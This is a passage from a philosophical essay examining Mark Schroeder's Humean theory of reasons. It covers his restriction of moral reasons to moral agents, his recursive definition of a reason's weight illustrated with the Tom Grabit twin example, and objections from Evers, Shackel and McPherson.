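It is hard to tell from our judgements about cases whether the concept includes it. Evers quotes Richard Joyce's observation that we condemn a criminal without first finding out what he wants. But if nearly any desire would support the reason, we wouldn't need to find out. The hypothesis fits less well with what we think when we ask *why* the shoe-buyer should help Katie. Her need is the reason, but according to Schroeder it is a reason for him because helping her might help him get shoes. Many people who agree that he has a reason to help her would reject that explanation.

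### The retreat to moral agents

In his reply to McPherson and Shafer-Landau, Schroeder gives up the most ambitious form of the hypothesis. He attributes the book's confidence partly to "youthful optimism" and now agrees with Shafer-Landau that moral reasons need not be explainable by nearly any desire. It is enough if each agent has *some* desire that explains them. He also admits that he overstated his difference from Velleman, since he too now needs ambitious claims about what agents must be like.

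He then makes the task easier by reducing the number of agents who must share these reasons. Young children and some animals have reasons and act on them, but they can't recognise moral reasons or appreciate their force. So perhaps moral reasons apply only to moral agents, and a Humean can appeal to whatever desires moral agency requires.

Schroeder sketches one such explanation, without fully committing himself to it. When an act is morally required, other people have reasons to expect it of us and to censure us if we don't do it. The explanation would first show why all moral agents have a reason to expect this behaviour of one another, and then why each of them has a reason to meet those legitimate expectations. To have that second reason, an agent needs a social desire, perhaps for love, esteem or approval, or just a desire not to be despised. Schroeder suspects that this is only one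 of several overlapping explanations.

This is more promising than Mary's shoes because it bears on the content of morality. Almost everyone's plans go better if other people don't attack them and sometimes help them, so it is easy to see why people with very different desires would expect such conduct of one another. Nobody's plans depend in the same way on other people painting fences green. However, Schroeder has not worked out the first step, which requires explaining a reason that all moral agents share, and he has struggled to give explanations of that kind.

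The drawback is that moral reasons now depend on what sort of person one is. If only the social desire supports them, they also lose the strong independence that Schroeder criticized Velleman's account for lacking, since anyone without that desire would lack the reasons. Other desires might support them too, but Schroeder has not said which.

Liz is the obvious test case, because Schroeder originally described her as not caring about morality or about other people's pain or approval. She might still want to be loved, or at least not want people to despise her. But if she has no such desire, and no other explanation applies to her, Schroeder must say that she is not a moral agent and that moral reasons do not apply to her. That is plausible for a small child, who can't understand why torture is wrong. But Liz may fully understand this and not care, and the objection was about people like her.

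## If strength of desire does not fix a reason's weight, what does?

Both of Schroeder's replies need an account of weight that doesn't rely on the strength of desires. The account has to imply that Margaret's reason to build a spacecraft has little weight, because otherwise his explanation of why we deny that she has this reason won't apply. It also has to imply that everyone's reason to help Katie has great weight.

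In the article, Schroeder plays down this need. He thinks a Humean can adopt whatever view of weight gives the right results, and he sketches his own only as an illustration. But he also wants to explain everything normative in terms of reasons, and reasons in terms of desires, so he can't use a view of weight that relies on some further normative fact. He works out his own account properly in the book, and Shackel, in *Still waiting for a plausible Humean theory of reasons*, thinks Hypotheticalism "pretty much stands or falls" with it.

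### The case against Proportionalism

Proportionalism fits Ronnie's case, but Schroeder thinks this is a weak motive for applying it to every reason, since any Humean who hopes to explain moral reasons will notice that it doesn't fit them. He suspects that the main motive is wanting a reduction. Humeans who explain reasons in non-normative terms need to explain weight in non-normative terms too, and strength of desire is a readily available way to do so.

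To meet this need, Proportionalism would have to explain what being weighty consists in, not merely identify which reasons are weighty. Schroeder argues that it is the wrong kind of view to do so. Ronnie's weightier reasons are the ones on which he *ought* to place more weight when he deliberates. This seems to be the same "ought" as in "Ronnie ought to go to the party", so a single analysis should cover both. If being weighty consisted in a close connection to a strong desire, we would need a special analysis of "ought" for placing weight, and it would not apply to going to parties. Schroeder makes the same point about "good", which seems to mean the same thing in "good reason", "good knife" and "good person".

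A proportionalist can resist this argument by agreeing that we ought to place more weight on weightier reasons but denying that their weight consists in this. Similarly, we ought to avoid more poisonous mushrooms more carefully, but their being poisonous consists in their chemistry. She then has to explain why we ought to place more weight on reasons backed by stronger desires, which Schroeder says in the book that Proportionalism cannot do. She can reply that if Ronnie wants to dance more than he wants anything else, giving the dancing more weight makes him more likely to go and dance, so his own desires support it. The argument therefore doesn't refute Proportionalism. It does point Humeans to another possible account of weight, and the cases of Margaret and Liz give them a motive to consider it.

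### Tom Grabit and his brothers

Schroeder models the weight of reasons on the weight of evidence, using an example that Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson published in 1969. You see Tom Grabit come out of the library, pull a book from under his shirt and cackle. This is a fairly good reason to believe that he stole it. But suppose Tom has an identical twin, Tim. Your reason is now weaker, even though having a twin isn't evidence that Tom is innocent. It still has some weight, because a third identical brother, Tam, would weaken it further. Schroeder concludes that Tim's existence is a reason to place less weight on what you saw.

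Other facts can weaken that reason in turn. If Mrs Grabit says that Tim is in Bangkok all week, you should worry less about him. But if she is a notorious liar, you should worry about him again. Eventually such facts run out, and you can work back to determine how good your original evidence is.

Schroeder thinks the weight of reasons for action works the same way. One set of reasons is weightier than another when it is correct to place more weight on it, and whether that is correct depends on the reasons for and against doing so. But this is circular as it stands, because those reasons determine what is correct only if one side is weightier than the other. The book's definition avoids the circularity by adding a case that doesn't mention weight.

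Write A ≻ B for "the set of reasons A is weightier than the set B", ∅ for a set with nothing in it, and W(A > B) for the set of all reasons of the right kind to place more weight on A than on B. There are then two ways for A ≻ B to be true:

- **Weight Base:** A ≠ ∅ and B = ∅. There are some reasons in A and none in B.
- **Weight Recursion:** W(A > B) ≻ W(B > A). The reasons to place more weight on A are weightier than the reasons to place more weight on B.

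To see the definition at work, suppose a friend of Tom's says that Tom was at home all day.

| Question | Reasons on one side | Reasons on the other |
|---|---|---|
| Did Tom steal the book? | A: you saw him with it | B: his friend says he was at home |
| Does A or B deserve more weight? | C: the friend often lies for Tom | D: Tom has an identical twin |
| Does C or D deserve more weight? | E: the twin is in Bangkok | ∅ |

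We start from the bottom row, where E contains a reason and the set opposite it is empty, so E ≻ ∅ by Weight Base. Since E is W(C > D) and the empty set is W(D > C), Weight Recursion gives C ≻ D. Since C is W(A > B) and D is W(B > A), applying Weight Recursion again gives A ≻ B, which means that what you saw outweighs what the friend says.

If the twin is not in Bangkok, both sides of the bottom row are empty. Weight Base then doesn't apply, so neither C nor D outweighs the other, and therefore neither A nor B does. That seems acceptable here, since it is unclear what to believe. But it means the definition ranks reasons only if the reasons on one side run out while some remain on the other.

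### Why Ryan's dislike of Katie should not count

Ryan can't stand Katie, so he has plenty of reasons to place less weight on her need for help. If these reasons counted, his reason to help her would be worse than other people's, but Schroeder wants the reason to help her to be equally good for everyone. This is why the definition is limited to reasons "of the right kind".

Schroeder uses chess to explain what makes a reason the right kind. All chess players have reasons to follow the rules because they are playing, and these reasons settle which moves are correct. If someone offers you £50 to move a rook diagonally, that gives you a reason to do it, but the move is still incorrect. In general, reasons of the right kind are those that everyone engaged in an activity shares because they are engaged in it. Philosophers need a distinction like this for other purposes too. A bribe might be a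 reason to admire a fraud, but it doesn't make him admirable, and Sharadin points out in *Schroeder on the Wrong Kind of Reasons Problem for Attitudes* that the same problem arises for every attitude we can have reasons for.

For weight, the relevant activity is placing weight on reasons, which according to Schroeder is just deciding what to do. Every agent does that, so only reasons that every agent shares can affect weight. Ryan's dislike can't affect it because it is peculiar to him. Now suppose everyone shares some reason to place more weight on Katie's need than on a comfortable evening at home, and nobody has a reason of the right kind to do the opposite. It follows from Weight Base and then Weight Recursion that her need outweighs the comfortable evening for every agent, however weak their background desires are.

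The same rule could make Margaret's reason light. Her longing for the Martian scene gives her reasons to place more weight on building a spacecraft, but other people don't share them. If everyone shares a reason to place more weight on keeping their savings, her reason to build is outweighed. The rule would then answer both objections. But Ronnie's love of dancing is as peculiar to him as Margaret's longing is to her. If the rule excludes it, Schroeder needs another explanation of why Ronnie's reason to go to the party gets weightier the more he wants to dance.

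### Evers on ice cream

Evers illustrates the problem with a choice between chocolate and vanilla ice cream. He likes both, but he had chocolate yesterday and enjoys some variation. This is an excellent reason for him to place more weight on his liking for vanilla. On Schroeder's account, however, it is the wrong kind of reason because not everyone has it, so it should make no difference.

Schroeder could try to derive it from a reason that everyone shares, as he did with Larry's reason to support his daughter. Perhaps every agent has a reason to place more weight on what she will enjoy more, and yesterday's chocolate only determines which flavour that is for Evers. This would also cover Ronnie's case. But it would not cover Ryan's, because he will not enjoy helping Katie. And it would bring back reasons that Schroeder wanted to exclude, since Margaret would be overjoyed by her scene on Mars.

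Schroeder could instead say that the relevant activity is narrower than deliberation. As Evers points out, someone choosing an ice cream flavour is both deliberating and deliberating about ice cream, and the people engaged in each activity may share different reasons. But Ryan can then say he is deciding whether to help someone he can't stand, and everyone engaged in that activity presumably has a reason to place less weight on the other person's need. Without a principled way to choose between descriptions of what Ryan is doing, Schroeder can't exclude Ryan's dislike.

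Evers also argues that the recursive definition presupposes the weights it is meant to explain. Tim's existence weakens your evidence without destroying it, so a fact that weakens a reason may still leave it stronger than its rivals. Evers infers that we can't know whether there are any reasons to place more weight on B than on A unless we already know how strong A and B are. This doesn't follow, because Schroeder defines a reason in terms of desires and what promotes them, without mentioning weight, and we can use that definition to determine whether there is *any* reason to do something.

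But Evers is right that reasons can weaken others to different degrees, and the definition has trouble with this. Suppose the bottom row of the table also includes, opposite the fact that the twin is in Bangkok, the fact that Tom's friend told the truth about him once, ten years ago. This is a very weak reason to take the friend's habit of lying less seriously. Yet the set opposite E is no longer empty, so Weight Base no longer applies there. Unless there is a further reason to place more weight on the fact about Bangkok, this very weak reason cancels a strong one.

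### Does the regress ever end?

Shackel objects that nothing in the definition ensures that it ranks any reasons at all, apart from ranking some reasons above none. He contrasts it with the standard recursive definition of addition. Let s(n) be the number after n. Then:

n + 1 = s(n)

n + s(m) = s(n + m)

To add 3 to 2, we apply the second line twice and then the first: 2 + 3 = s(2 + 2) = s(s(2 + 1)) = s(s(s(2))) = 5. Each use of the second line reduces the number we are adding by one, so we always reach the first line. Weight Recursion doesn't bring us closer to Weight Base in this way. It replaces one pair of sets with another, which may be just as large, and the replacements may never end. Even if the reasons run out, they may run out on both sides at once. Schroeder accepted in correspondence with Shackel that his definition differs from standard ones in this respect, but he remained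 confident that it captures the basic structure of weight.

Shackel doubts that we understand the reasons involved. After two steps we are looking for reasons to place more weight on the reasons for weighting D above E than on the reasons for weighting E above D. He thinks nobody could weigh such things. But the twin's being in Bangkok is a reason of this sort, and it is easy to understand even though its description is complicated. Shackel is more convincing when he says that an example about evidence doesn't show that Humean reasons for action run out in the right pattern. Schroeder has described how Katie's need could outweigh Ryan's comfort, but he hasn't identified the shared reasons that would make it do so.

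Shackel also finds conflicts between the definition and the principles Schroeder wants it to support. Suppose your toothache is a reason to call the dentist, and a good review is a reason to buy a novel. It is correct to place more weight on the toothache when deciding whether to call the dentist, and more weight on the review when deciding whether to buy the novel. So if a reason is weightier whenever it is correct to place more weight on it, each reason outweighs the other, which is impossible.

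Schroeder's more careful statement of the principle avoids the contradiction by comparing only reasons to do the same thing. But he also holds that you ought to do something when your reasons to do it outweigh your reasons *not* to do it, and these are not reasons to do the same thing. The restriction would therefore prevent him from explaining what anyone ought to do.

The obvious repair is to compare reasons that bear on the same decision, since reasons for and against calling the dentist both bear on whether to call. Shackel grants that repairs may be possible but thinks each needs a motivation that a Humean can accept. Schroeder questions whether every adjustment needs a specifically Humean motivation. In this case, ordinary thinking about deliberation seems to provide enough motivation.

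### The effect of explosion

If every consideration gives everyone a reason for every act, as McPherson fears, Schroeder's account of weight fails. Placing more weight on A than on B is an act, and so is the reverse, so everyone would have reasons to do both. The same would be true at every later step. No set of reasons would ever be empty, so Weight Base would never apply and no reason would outweigh another. Schroeder then couldn't dismiss the unwanted reasons as having little weight.

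Even without explosion, one shared reason on each side at every step would be enough to cause this. Yet if Schroeder makes promotion harder to get rid of the shared reasons he doesn't want, he may also lose the ones he does want, leaving both sides empty. McPherson guesses that a Humean will have to choose between Hypotheticalism and agent-neutral reasons, and that Schroeder's attractive account of weight is tied to agent-neutral reasons.

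In his reply, Schroeder first corrects Shafer-Landau, who had taken him to say that a reason's weight is the weight that everyone who deliberates *would* place on it. By that standard, Liz's indifference to children's pain would count against its having any weight. Schroeder's view is that the weight of a reason is what every deliberator would *have reasons of the right kind* to place on it, whether or not they do. He then separates five parts of the account:

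1. A reason has as much weight as it is correct to give it.
2. Reasons of the right kind determine what it is correct to do.
3. Reasons of the right kind are those that an activity generates.
4. An activity generates the reasons that everyone engaged in it necessarily shares.
5. For weight, the relevant activity is deliberation, which all agents and only agents engage in.

Schroeder regards parts 1 to 3 as essential. He says he could conceivably replace part 4 and adopted part 5 largely for convenience. He needs this flexibility because he now suggests that only moral agents share moral reasons. A small child decides what to do but may have no reason to place weight on Katie's need. If the child lacks that reason but counts as a deliberator, then not every deliberator shares the reason, so it can't make Katie's need weighty for anyone. Schroeder accepts that he would need a more realistic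 view of who counts as a deliberator.

He can also concede Evers's ice cream example, which is a problem only for parts 4 and 5. But those parts exclude Ryan's dislike, and until he replaces them, he cannot explain why Ryan's reason to help Katie is as good as anyone else's.

Schroeder doesn't know whether he can avoid both too few shared reasons and too many, but he thinks the theory's potential justifies continuing to work on it. He told Richard Marshall, in *being for*, that this attitude separates him from David Enoch, a defender of irreducible moral facts who wrote a critical notice of the book for the *Philosophical Review*. Enoch compares theories by their "plausibility points", whereas Schroeder sees many of them as unfinished research programmes and cares more about what they could achieve than about how much work they need. Hypotheticalism's potential is a good reason to keep developing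 it, but not much of a reason to believe it.

### Other accounts of weight for a Humean

A Humean who gives up the recursive definition could return to Proportionalism, which Rieder still defended in 2016, but she would then have to deal with Margaret's overwhelming reason to build a spacecraft. She could also keep only half of Proportionalism and let a reason's weight depend on how well the action promotes a desire but not on how strong the desire is. Shackel suggests that this could explain why one reason for an action is weightier than another reason for the same action, since the weightier one may show that the action is more likely to succeed. But he sees no basis for comparing reasons that rest on different desires if we ignore the strength of those desires. This view also would not help with Katie's case, because helping her barely raises the shoe-buyer's chance of getting shoes.

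Shackel also considers building the ordering by comparing small sets of reasons and using the results to compare larger ones. He worries that the ordering might depend on which comparisons we make first.

His most radical suggestion is that desires explain which reasons we have, while the weights of those reasons are irreducible, objective facts. Margaret's desire would give her a reason that weighs very little, and the reason to help Katie would weigh a lot. This would give both results Schroeder wants without needing a recursive definition.

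Shackel expects both Humeans and their opponents to dislike the combination, and Schroeder has particular grounds for rejecting it. According to his *Précis*, the book was meant to defend a reduction of everything normative. As he explained to Marshall, one of his main motives is to explain why two cases can't differ morally without some non-moral difference. Irreducible weights would leave part of this unexplained. Two people with exactly the same desires and circumstances presumably could not have reasons of different weights, but the theory would not explain why.

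The proposal also makes it hard to see why reasons should depend on desires at all. If an irreducible fact can make Katie's need weigh heavily for the shoe-buyer when he has only a weak desire for anything that helping her would bring, it could presumably do so when he has no such desire.
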